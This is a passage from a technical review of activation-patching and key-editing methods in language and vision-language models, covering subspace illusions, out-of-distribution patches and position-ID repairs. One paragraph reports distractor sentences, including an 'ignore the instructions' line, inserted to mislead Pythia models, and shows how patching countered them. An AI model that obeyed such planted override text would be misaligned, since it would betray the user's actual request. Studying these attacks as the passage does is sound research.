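Changing $N$ or $B$ in the donor had no effect on the answer, so the connection did not carry $N/B^D$. It carried only the digit position, although the token contained much more information. Patching layer 1 alone was less consistent, producing the donor's answer 81, 79 and 43 per cent of the time in the three models.

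Darade and Thorat replaced keys and values together, so their experiment can't distinguish whether the donor changed how much the output tokens attended to the $D$ token or what information they got from it. The value seems more likely to have carried the digit position, since the output tokens need the content of the $D$ token and not just its location. Patching the key alone and then the value alone would separate these effects. The models also used learned position embeddings instead of RoPE, and the $D$ token was always in the same place, so the patch didn't change any rotation angle.

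The same restriction could improve the image experiments. If only the final token attends to the edited keys, the image patches attend to one another as before. An edit in the early layers then can't disrupt the grouping of patches into objects, which would remove one possible reason the all-layer edit in Qwen2-VL worked poorly. The restriction would also show whether the final token relies on the position IDs directly or whether the effect passes through other tokens.

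### Shared keys, cached keys and objects made of several tokens

In many recent models, groups of query heads share the same keys and values to save memory. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only eight sets of keys, so editing one key changes the attention of four heads. If an experimenter ranks the heads individually and edits the key used by the top-ranked head, the edit also affects three others that may do something else. The experimenter can avoid this by editing the query, which belongs to a single head, or by making a separate copy of the shared key for each query head just before the model calculates the attention scores and editing only one copy.

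Assouel and colleagues made a still broader edit. They chose the layers for their feature retrieval heads, but changed the keys of every head in those layers. The edit's success therefore doesn't prove that the feature retrieval heads alone produced the effect.

**Keys in the cache.** A model generating text usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) notes that RoPE has already rotated the keys in this cache. An experimenter who exchanges two cached keys is therefore doing a rotated-key swap, perhaps unintentionally.

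A cached key's angle is easy to correct because rotations can be reversed exactly and added together. Rotating each pair by $\omega_j(a-b)$ gives a key cached at position $b$ the right angle for position $a$. In the example with two keys, turning the cached key B back by 20° changes its angle from 233.13° to 213.13° and gives a score of 0.974, the same as the unrotated-key swap. *Spool* (2026), a system for processing long videos, uses the same method to renumber the tokens it keeps. Changing only the position numbers would leave the stored keys at their old angles.

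The cache also affects how long an edit lasts. If an experimenter edits a key before the model stores it, the edit lasts for the whole answer. Code that edits keys only as the model calculates them will miss those already in the cache. Dinh and colleagues deliberately limited their swap to the prompt and let the models return to their original keys and values after the first generated token. For an answer such as "orange triangle", such an edit could change the colour but not the shape, which would look like a binding error. Experimenters who score complete answers should check that the edit is still active when the model generates the last word.

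**Keys with separate positional coordinates.** Some models keep content and position separate in the key. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined multi-head latent attention, which compresses the content of keys and values into one vector and keeps the RoPE information in another. Probes recovered little positional information from the compressed vector. In such a model, an experimenter can change the angle or the content by overwriting the corresponding vector. In models that rotate only some coordinates of each key, swapping the angle should change only those coordinates.

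**Objects that cover several tokens.** In the synthetic images, each shape covers four patches, and attention to any of them can reveal its colour. Suppose a head gives each patch of object A a score of 2 and each patch of object B a score of 0. With no other tokens, A receives 88 per cent of the attention. Swapping the keys of one patch from each object reduces this to 69 per cent, so the head's output would still mostly reflect A's colour. Swapping all four reduces it to 12 per cent. An edit to a single patch could therefore fail even if the hypothesis is correct.

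Assouel and colleagues added the same difference vector to all four keys of an object, which moves the object as a whole and preserves the differences between its patches. This method also works when two objects cover different numbers of patches, whereas exchanging keys one for one requires equal numbers. In photographs, patches at the edge of an object also contain background, so the experimenter has to decide which patches belong to the object before calculating the average. Including too many patches would dilute the position ID, and leaving some out would let the model locate the object through the patches that kept their old keys.

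## Replacing or shifting the residual stream at one token

Unlike editing a token's keys, editing its residual stream also changes its queries in later layers. The final token's residual stream is therefore a natural place to repair a positional error, because the heads that retrieve the answer compute their queries from it. But the edit can also introduce a lot of information other than position.

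### Four edits

Let $x$ be the recipient's residual stream at the chosen token and layer, and $x^{\text{don}}$ the donor's residual stream at the matching site. The prototype $\mu_b$ is the average of $x^{\text{don}}$ over donor runs whose target is at position $b$. The columns of $P$ are orthonormal and span the subspace thought to hold positional information.

Suppose the vector has only three entries: the target's place, its colour and a record of the caption so far. The target is at place 4, but the recipient's place signal is blurred to 2.5, so the recipient's vector is (2.5, 6, 1). The donor's vector is (4, −2, 5). The prototypes for places 4 and 2 are (4, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 3). Their colour entries are 0 because the donors' colours cancel out.

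| Edit | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | $x' = x^{\text{don}}$ | (4, −2, 5) |
| Replace it with a prototype | $x' = \mu_4$ | (4, 0, 3) |
| Replace only a subspace | $x' = x + PP^{\top}(x^{\text{don}} - x)$ | (4, 6, 1) |
| Add a difference of prototypes | $x' = x + \alpha(\mu_4 - \mu_2)$, with $\alpha = 1$ | (4.5, 6, 1) |

Replacing the whole residual vector at one token transfers the donor's colour and caption record along with its position, overwriting the recipient's. As *Copying Before Suppression* points out, such a patch locates a state that matters but doesn't identify which feature within it matters.

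Averaging the donors into a **prototype** removes whatever varies independently of position among them but keeps whatever they share, such as a caption that always describes five objects. Replacing the recipient's residual stream with this average also erases the recipient's own content. This does no harm if later layers can retrieve that content from other tokens, but it can cause new errors otherwise.

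**Subspace.** The recipient keeps everything outside the subspace. Hindupur and colleagues use this formula, which becomes whole-vector replacement when $P$ is the identity matrix. If $P$ also captures some colour information, the edit transfers that too, and if $P$ misses part of the positional signal, the recipient keeps part of its old position.

**Difference of prototypes.** This edit keeps the existing signal and shifts the position it encodes by a fixed amount. Any blur in the recipient's signal therefore remains, and the result is 4.5 instead of 4. The experimenter also has to choose a starting position, and in a failed run the wrong answer may be the only evidence of what that position was. These limits make the edit better suited to getting a model to answer about a different object than to repairing a blurred signal.

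Dai and colleagues combined a subspace with a shift in Llama2-7B. Their prompts put seven objects in seven boxes and asked what the first box contained. They edited the stream at the box's letter in layer 8:

$$x' = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v).$$

Here $B$ projects onto the subspace that holds the order of the boxes, $v$ is a step of 2.5, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ is 3. Taken literally, the formula also multiplies the existing coordinates in the subspace by $1 + \alpha$, so an edit of zero steps still changes the residual stream.

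In one prompt, one step changed the answer from "coffee", the first object, to "stone", the second. Two steps and three steps both gave "map", the third. Dai and colleagues explain that each rank covers a range of values along the direction, so a fixed step can stay within a range or skip one. When they replaced the fixed steps with average differences between ranks, the results were similar.

### Too early and too late

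An edit that does nothing at one layer can succeed completely a few layers later. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) measured this in Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options. A marker token precedes each option's name and description, and the model computes the option's score at that token.

Khan and colleagues moved each name onto another option's description. The accuracy of their fine-tuned version of Laya fell from 90.3 to 26.6 per cent, because the model usually followed the names. They then copied vectors from the original run into the swapped run, one kind of token and one layer at a time (numbering layers from 0), and measured how much of the correct option's lost lead this restored.

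| Tokens patched | Layer 8 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Patching the markers at an early layer gives them clean vectors, but layers 13 to 16 then read the swapped names and reintroduce the error. By layer 20, the markers already contain the relevant information from the names, so correcting the names has little effect. Khan and colleagues confirmed this by blocking attention from each marker to its own name in layers 14 to 17, which reduced the share of answers that followed the name from 66.9 to 16.2 per cent.

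The perfect score at layer 24 is the least informative number in the table, because copying the markers' vectors so close to the output amounts to copying the answer.

A positional patch has to fall between these extremes. Assouel and colleagues patched Qwen2-VL at layer 18, which meets this requirement because the target's location is clearest from that layer on, while its colour and shape are clearest only from layer 23.

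### Request-patching

A whole-vector patch at the final token can repair wrong answers. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave language models short stories followed by questions, such as which city the story takes place in. Donor and recipient could differ in both story and question. In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 32 layers, the result of the patch depended on the layer:

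- Before layer 13, the model still answered the recipient's question about the recipient's story.
- At layers 15 and 16, it answered the donor's question about the recipient's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts.
- After layer 27, it gave the donor's answer, which comes from the donor's story.

Variengien and Winsor call the middle result request-patching. They found it in 98 of 106 model-task combinations, in models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. It also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. The vector therefore seems to encode the request rather than the question's wording or position in the prompt.

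They then used the patch against distractors, which are sentences in the prompt meant to make the model name a wrong city. One distractor, containing the phrase "the next story is located in" followed by another city, misled the small Pythia-410m. Another, a Russian sentence about a different city repeated seven times, misled the larger Pythia-12b. A third, an instruction to ignore the instructions that followed, misled neither model.

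The donor was a single prompt without a distractor, whose answer a person could check. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Patch | No distractor | "Next story" | Russian | "Ignore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | No | 97 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Pythia-410m | Yes | 100 | 70.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-12b | No | 100 | 90.5 | 15.5 | 100 |
| Pythia-12b | Yes | 98 | 89.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

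One donor prompt can't contain the right city for every story, so the patch can't have repaired the answers by copying them from the donor. The distractors must therefore have caused their damage largely through the final token's vector at the patched layer. But the experiment replaced the whole vector, so it doesn't identify which part was damaged, and nothing suggests that the damaged part was a positional feature.

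The "next story" distractor caused a 9.5 per cent error rate in Pythia-12b, and patching didn't reduce it. Variengien and Winsor note that their patch overwrites only the processing of the request and can't ensure that the model processes the story correctly. A positional patch at the final token also can't repair an error that begins at the tokens from which the model later reads the answer.

### The subspace illusion

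*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace can change the output as expected through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Patching a subspace is therefore not necessarily a cleaner test than replacing the whole vector.

Their argument needs only two dimensions. The horizontal axis is a disconnected direction, along which donor and recipient differ but which later layers ignore. The vertical axis is a dormant direction, which is 0 in every ordinary run but would affect the answer if it weren't. The donor is at (1, 0) and the recipient at (−1, 0). The experimenter patches along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

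$$x' = x + \left(v^{\top}x^{\text{don}} - v^{\top}x\right)v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The patch has turned a horizontal difference that doesn't affect the answer into a vertical signal that does. Neither run contained a vertical signal, and patching along either axis alone would not have changed the output.

This problem can occur even in a small network whose three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$. The network's output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, but the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1.

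Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for a positional feature in GPT-2 Small. The task was again to name the recipient of an object, who is the person named only once. Heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to find the right name. The feedforward block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing to the task.

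They searched for a direction in that block with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired answers. They ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the correct name's logit lead each patch removed and how often the model switched to the wrong name. Removing 100 per cent of the lead means that the two names' logits are equal on average.

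| What they patched | Lead removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feedforward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feedforward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feedforward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the block's output by itself, and swapping the whole activation slightly increased the correct name's lead. Such directions are easy to find there because the block's last matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after giving the block random weights.

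The residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything the final token has collected passes through it, so no earlier component's signal can bypass the patch. Every direction in it also affects some later layer. To run the test there, Makelov and colleagues therefore had to define "disconnected" directions as those that don't affect the queries of three particular heads.

### The reply

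Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which some of them had developed. Their main objection is that removing the disconnected part can make a correct direction look wrong. In the small network, the correct direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). It overlaps with (0, −1, 2), a direction that doesn't affect the output, and removing the overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. This is a fifth of the full effect, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion too.

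They also criticise the measure, saying that a patch has found no relevant structure if it removes 46.7 per cent of the lead but switches only 4.2 per cent of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a task and that three contributions of this size would change the answer.

In an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A further objection, from Wu and colleagues, is that such a direction only has to return the donor's answer. They argue that experimenters should fit directions to many examples and test them on different ones.

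The counterexample weakens the test with the disconnected part, but it doesn't explain why swapping the whole feedforward activation failed. If the block normally passed on the name's position, that swap should have moved the answer towards the other name. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block might contain two signals that cancel out, though they think this unlikely.

Both groups locate the name's position in the residual stream, so the dispute is also narrower than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues intervened on a single direction in the residual stream, they obtained the predicted answer in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent in the feedforward block. An experimenter trying to repair a positional error should therefore fit the direction in the residual stream and compare its effect with that of replacing the whole vector at the same site.

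### States the model never reaches by itself

Activating a dormant direction is one way a patch can create a vector that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose that all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), whose length of about 1.41 puts it outside the circle. In language models, they found that patches using mean differences, DAS and sparse autoencoders (networks that split a vector into many separate features) all produced vectors measurably different from natural ones.

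Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it. To show when it isn't, Grant and colleagues constructed a network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above 0, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two possible input vectors:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either B vector makes the network answer A. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the change comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive for all four natural inputs, while for the other B vector, the edit works through a unit that A inputs also activate. An experimenter who checked only the answers would count both edits as successes and miss this difference.

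The same network shows that a prototype patch can fail even when the class depends entirely on the vector it replaces. The average of the two A vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three hidden units are 0 for this input, so the network classifies the A prototype as B. When a prototype patch has no effect, it is worth trying single donor vectors, or prototypes averaged over a narrower set of runs, before rejecting the hypothesis.

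*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, includes a check for unnatural vectors. It measures the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(x' - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x' - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural vectors at the same site, and flags patches with $D$ above 2. That limit suits a single dimension. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, natural vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution would themselves have a distance of about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so the check would flag almost everything. A better limit comes from the distances of natural vectors that weren't used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

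A more direct check is to compare the patched run with an unpatched run on an input that should produce the same state. Variengien and Winsor did this with a prompt that combined the recipient's story with the donor's question. The attention patterns of the later components and their direct effects on the output differed by less than 12 per cent between the two runs, which is good evidence that request-patching uses the model's normal machinery. In a repair experiment, the patched run can be compared with a run on the same kind of input that the model gets right without patching.

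When the experimenter learns the subspace by gradient descent, the training can discourage unnatural vectors. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for the distance between each patched vector and an average of natural vectors with the intended features. In a synthetic task, this reduced the departure from natural vectors along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy. They stress that a smaller departure lowers the risk of activating an unused pathway but doesn't eliminate it. They also recommend testing a patch in several contexts, because an edit that looks harmless in one can change the answer in another.

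### Layer numbers and a patch that worked everywhere

Some studies count layers from 0 and others from 1. Wu and colleagues added a correction explaining that their "8th layer" is the ninth. Software that stores the residual stream often puts the embedding first, so a model with 40 layers has 41 stored vectors per token, and the vector with index 15 is the input to layer 15 if layers are counted from 0. An error of one layer can change the result. In Pythia-2.8b, for example, request-patching had no effect at layer 14 and full effect at layer 15.

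*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) had a larger mismatch. The study added a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to a question, then copied the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time. In StableLM-2 1.6B, the patch appeared to fully restore the correct token's logit at every layer, including the first. Average recovery on one group of questions was 1.38, well above the level of the correct run. Marín traced this to code that organised the model's layers differently, which made the patch insert nearly final vectors at every layer. Marín therefore excluded the model from the conclusions.

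Even a correctly implemented patch might not have located anything in this design. Marín describes two runs that differ only in their last token. Copying the correct run's vector at that token makes the rest of the computation identical to the correct run's, so recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer. The wide scatter in StableLM-2, with standard deviations of about 0.8, still suggests a fault, but the average recovery of about 0 in LLaMA-2 13B, which Marín treats as a valid result, is just as hard to explain. Patching can show when information reaches a token only if the runs also differ at an earlier token that supplies the information.

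Recovery can exceed 1 without a bug. In GPT-2 Small, patching one direction of the residual stream reduced the correct name's lead more than patching the whole stream did, presumably because the rest of the vector partly counteracts that direction.

### Tokens that don't line up

Two prompts can have the same structure but different numbers of tokens. If "billing" is one token and "data_corruption" is several, every later token shifts, and copying by token index puts vectors in the wrong places. Khan and colleagues instead copied by role, from marker to marker and from name to name. They patched a name only if it had the same number of tokens in both runs, which was true of 86 per cent of the names. Leaving out the rest avoids misaligned patches, but the results then apply only to names that match in length.

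The final token is easier to match, but the prompt has to end where the experimenter thinks it does. Marín assumed each answer was one token, but Qwen2 1.5B's tokenizer split several answers into multiple tokens. The code therefore read vectors from the middle of those answers, and the vectors showed no difference between correct and incorrect answers in any layer. This result could easily have been mistaken for a finding about small models.

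Some architectures also make patches at certain tokens ineffective. Gemma-4-E4B-it has 42 layers, but the last 18 reuse keys and values from earlier layers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) points out that later computation therefore never uses the residual stream at non-final tokens from layer 23 onward. A patch there has no effect, whatever the vector contains, so a null result provides no evidence about position.

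Two quick tests catch most of these faults. The first patches a run with its own stored vectors, which should leave the output unchanged. Khan and colleagues report a difference of exactly 0.0 between the patched and unpatched outputs. This test would have exposed the mismatch in StableLM-2, because inserting a nearly final vector into an early layer changes the output even when the vector comes from the same run. But code that never applies the patch also passes. The second test uses prompts of equal length and replaces the residual stream at every token of one layer with the donor's. In a standard transformer, the output must then match the donor's. Neither test detects a patch at the wrong token, so the experimenter should also print the donor and recipient tokens side by side.

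## Does restoring the positional signal remove the errors?

Assouel and colleagues took the positional signal from images a model describes well and inserted it into runs on images it describes badly. In the 2025 version of their paper, they did this by replacing the whole residual stream at one token of Qwen2-VL. In the 2026 version, they replaced only the outputs of the ID selection heads, in four other models.

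### Images with distinct and with shared features

The easier images have high feature entropy, meaning their objects share few colours or shapes. The low-entropy images contain every combination of a small set of colours and shapes. No two objects are identical, but each shares its colour with some objects and its shape with others.

| Grid | Low entropy | High entropy | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
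| 2×2 (4 objects) | All combinations of 2 colours and 2 shapes | The 4 most distinct combinations of 4 colours and 4 shapes | 1,600 |
| 3×3 (9 objects) | All combinations of 3 colours and 3 shapes | 9 objects, each with its own colour and shape | 4,050 |
| 4×4 (16 objects) | All combinations of 4 colours and 4 shapes | 16 combinations of 9 colours and 9 shapes | 5,120 |

In a low-entropy 3×3 image, a red square shares its colour with two objects and its shape with two more, so four of the other eight objects partly match its description, compared with none in a high-entropy 3×3 image. The contrast is weaker in the 4×4 grid, where some of the 16 objects must share a colour if only nine colours are available.

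Low-entropy images also make the wrong answers harder to interpret. Because every combination of colour and shape is present, any mixture of features also describes a real object in the picture. If the missing object is a green triangle and the model writes "blue triangle", it may have located the right object but given it a neighbour's colour, or it may have described the actual blue triangle.

Representational similarity analysis gave the first evidence that position was involved. In low-entropy images, the position of each described object was less clear at its caption tokens, and the position of the missing object was less clear at the final token. A lower correlation could mean that the signal is blurred in every run, or that it is always sharp but points to the wrong cell in some runs. Replacing the signal should help in either case.

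### Replacing the residual stream in Qwen2-VL

Assouel and colleagues made a prototype for each grid cell by averaging the final token's residual stream at layer 18 over the high-entropy runs whose missing object was in that cell. They then ran the model on low-entropy images and replaced the final token's residual stream at layer 18 with the prototype for the cell that held the missing object.

If the prototypes include every high-entropy trial, each one averages 450 runs for the 3×3 grid and 320 for the 4×4 grid. Every object in the set was the missing one equally often in each cell, so a prototype favours no particular colour or shape. The patched model still had to get the colour and shape from the picture to answer "green triangle".

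| Grid | High entropy | Low entropy | Low entropy, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.01 |
| 4×4 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.02 |

The patch reduced wrong answers from 11 to 6 per 100 on the smaller grid and from 41 to 30 per 100 on the larger one. Assouel and colleagues describe this as recovering about half of the performance gap, and conclude that degraded position IDs are a key factor in the model's difficulty with such scenes.

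Layer 18 may have been slightly too early. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) patched the final token of the same model while it answered questions about three squares in a row, such as the colour of the square to the left of another. The donor and recipient examples had different colours and asked about different directions. The patch had no effect up to layer 19. From layer 20 to layer 22, the model named the colour in the recipient's picture at the position of the donor's answer. From layer 23, it gave the donor's answer.

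The tasks differ, and the two studies may number layers differently. But if heads add the positional signal at similar layers in the caption task, those in layers 19 to 21 would have added the recipient's own weak signal to the prototype after the patch. A slightly later patch might then have repaired more errors.

### Patching the ID selection heads in four models

In the second experiment, Assouel and colleagues made a narrower edit. They ranked the heads by causal mediation score and averaged the outputs of the top ID selection heads over high-entropy trials, again separately for each cell. This time they used only trials that the model had answered correctly. In the low-entropy runs, they replaced those heads' outputs with the averages and left everything else at the final token unchanged.

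| Model | High entropy | Low entropy | Low entropy, patched | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 4.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 11.1 |

The paper doesn't report the number of heads or the size of the grid. If the experiment used all the trials in either the 2×2 or the 3×3 set, even the 4.6-point gain is too large to be due to chance. The experiment extends the finding to new models and a more specific site, but it doesn't replicate the first experiment, because Qwen2-VL is not among the four models.

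The paper attributes the small gain in LLaVA-1.5 7B to poor donor signals. The model was right on only 70.3 per cent of high-entropy images, so its position IDs were presumably less precise there too, and a less precise prototype repairs less. This is plausible, but two details are hard to reconcile with it. LLaVA-1.5 13B did only 4.7 points better on the high-entropy images but gained more than twice as much. The prototypes also came only from successful trials, which should have excluded most of the runs with a poor signal.

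The ID selection heads may have less influence in the smaller LLaVA model. Their highest mediation score there was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for the feature retrieval heads. In the 13B model, the corresponding scores were about 0.35 and 0.6. Alternatively, more of the smaller model's errors may arise during feature retrieval, where a better positional signal can't help much. Four models are too few to decide between these explanations.

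Assouel and colleagues (2026) call the result causal evidence that "position ID failures are responsible for binding errors". In the abstract, they attribute binding errors in general to breakdowns of the mechanisms they found. This broader claim is too strong, because LLaVA-1.5 7B was still wrong on two thirds of the images after the patch.

### The donor supplies the answer's place

The main objection is that, for each low-entropy image, the experimenters looked up which cell held the missing object and inserted the prototype for that cell. The patch didn't contain the object's colour or shape, but it did give the model the object's location, and finding that location is most of the task. Pointing to the right object would help a person whether they had misread the caption, lost count of the objects or not understood the question, so the improvement wouldn't show which of these had gone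 wrong.

Another experiment by Assouel and colleagues illustrates the problem. They asked models questions such as "what is the color of the object that is directly left of" a reference object, and added the correct object's average position ID, estimated from the caption task, to the outputs of the top 100 ID selection heads. Accuracy rose markedly in the five models that had room to improve. This is good evidence for their claim that models use the same position IDs in different tasks, but we can infer little from it about why the models had been failing. The patch would also have helped a model that couldn't work out what "left of" meant, because it did that step for the model.

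The patch could also compensate for a fault later in the model. Suppose the index at the final token is as good as it ever is, but the keys of neighbouring objects are too similar in low-entropy images. A feature retrieval head might then give the target a score of 2 and a neighbour a score of 1, which puts 73 per cent of its attention on the target. If the patch doubles the strength of the query, the scores become 4 and 2 and the target's share rises to 88 per cent, so the answer improves even though the fault is in the keys. This is a realistic possibility because averaging over hundreds of runs removes noise, so a prototype can be cleaner than the signal in any single run, even one the model gets right without help.

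In the runs that the patch corrected, the picture's tokens still contained the right colour and shape, and the later layers could retrieve them when given a clear index. The errors were therefore not yet inevitable at the point of the patch. The similarity analysis had also found a weaker signal at this site in the same kind of image. Together, these findings make it likely that shared features led to wrong answers partly through poor position IDs. They don't show that the model's own index was bad in each corrected run. A control that inserts the wrong cell's prototype would be needed to show how much of the gain, if any, depends on the position inserted.

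### What might weaken the signal

Assouel and colleagues say they don't know why position IDs deteriorate when objects share features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping group, suggests an answer. In a search task, the researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B many coloured letters and asked whether a particular one, such as a green T, was present. The model attended mainly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape, and much less to those that shared neither.

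They link this to how the model represents objects. Objects that shared one feature had moderately similar representations. If "green T" had its own code, a green L would be no more similar to it than a red L is. The observed pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from separate codes for colour and shape, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from a code for each combination.

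Attention of this kind could blur a position ID before the final token ever receives it. When the model reads "red square" in the caption, it has to find the red square in the picture and retrieve its place. Suppose that an object's attention score is 2 for each feature that matches:

| Objects in a 3×3 grid | Score | Share of attention, high entropy | Share of attention, low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
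| The red square | 4 | 87% | 62% |
| Objects that share one feature | 2 | None present | 34% in total |
| Objects that share no feature | 0 | 13% in total | 5% in total |

In the low-entropy image, the model retrieves more than a third of its information from the wrong places. After eight such descriptions, its record of which cells the caption has covered would be unreliable, and so would its choice of the remaining cell.

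On this account, the model first fails to match names to objects, which weakens the position ID, and the weak ID then leads to the error. A patch at the final token would still repair the error, because it replaces the damaged result. Correcting the cause would require intervening earlier, at the caption tokens where the ID retrieval heads work. The evidence that poor matching weakens the position ID is still correlational, since Haputhanthri and colleagues observed where attention went but didn't change it to see whether the position IDs improved.

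*Lost in the Slots* (2026) also places the fault after the image has become tokens, concluding that binding failures arise mainly in the language model. The study passed an ordinary image and a copy with a blacked-out background through the same vision encoder, the network that turns pixels into tokens. It then combined the object tokens of one with the background tokens of the other before the language model received them. The conclusion is consistent with a repair that works at layer 18 of the language model, although the failures in the study may not have been positional.

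### Repairs that don't use the target's place

One way to meet the objection is to strengthen positional information everywhere, without saying which place is the right one. Cui and colleagues tried this on 2,687 photographs, with questions about whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. They first trained linear probes to recognise an object's place from its image tokens. They then added the probe directions to all the image tokens of the photographs:

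$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + \alpha_i\, p_i,$$

where $e_t$ is the vector of image token $t$, $p_i$ is the probe direction for place $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is a strength between 1 and 15. As a control, they added random directions.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | Probe directions | Failures corrected (random) | Failures corrected (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 9.6% | 40.2% |
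| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 13.1% | 54.5% |

The edit needs no information about where the objects are. The probe directions did about four times as well as random ones. Cui and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder's spatial information matters for these failures and that strengthening it corrects them.

The table overstates the method's benefit, though, because each accuracy equals the original accuracy plus the corrected failures, with nothing subtracted for right answers that the edit spoiled. This is probably because the figures allow a different strength for each image. When a question has only two plausible answers, a search over many strengths can find one that happens to flip a wrong answer. The comparison with random directions allowed the same search, but a direction that means "left" might be better than a random one at making the model say "left". Stronger evidence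 is that the gains persisted when Cui and colleagues chose the strength on one set of images and tested it on failures from another.

How the edit works is less clear. As printed, the formula adds the same vector to every image token, so it can't directly increase the difference between a token on the left and one on the right. Editing with probes for horizontal position also corrected 33 per cent of the failures on vertical questions, compared with 35 per cent for vertical probes. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the same code for order on both axes. It could also mean that the edit makes the model rely more on the image in general.

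A model can also be trained to find the positions itself. Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering, and another to answer directly. Both learned to count on images with up to 10 objects. On images with 11 to 15, the version that wrote coordinates first still did well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero for the larger counts.

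The pointing model was not given the objects' locations, so the objection does not apply to this repair. It is still a weak test of the positional explanation, because pointing makes the model process one object at a time and describe it in words that it can read back later. Either of these could improve counting even if the model's position IDs were already adequate.

### When the positional signal is too influential

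Positional information can cause errors in long texts by having too much influence. Many language models use facts at the beginning or end of a prompt more reliably than facts in the middle, a tendency known as position bias. *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traced part of this bias to the residual stream.

In one experiment, Mistral-7B had to retrieve the value of one key from a list of 50 key-value pairs. The causal mask in layers 2 to 8 was changed so that the tokens of the relevant pair couldn't attend to earlier pairs, which should make that pair look like the first in the list. Attention to the pair rose in layers 15 to 20, and the model retrieved its value more often wherever the pair was. When the pair was in the middle of the list, attention to it became almost as strong as at the beginning. Since the mask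 in layers 15 to 20 was unchanged, the effect must have reached them through the residual stream. Changing the pair's position numbers in the position embedding to those of the first pair had no such benefit, and it lowered accuracy when the pair was near the end.

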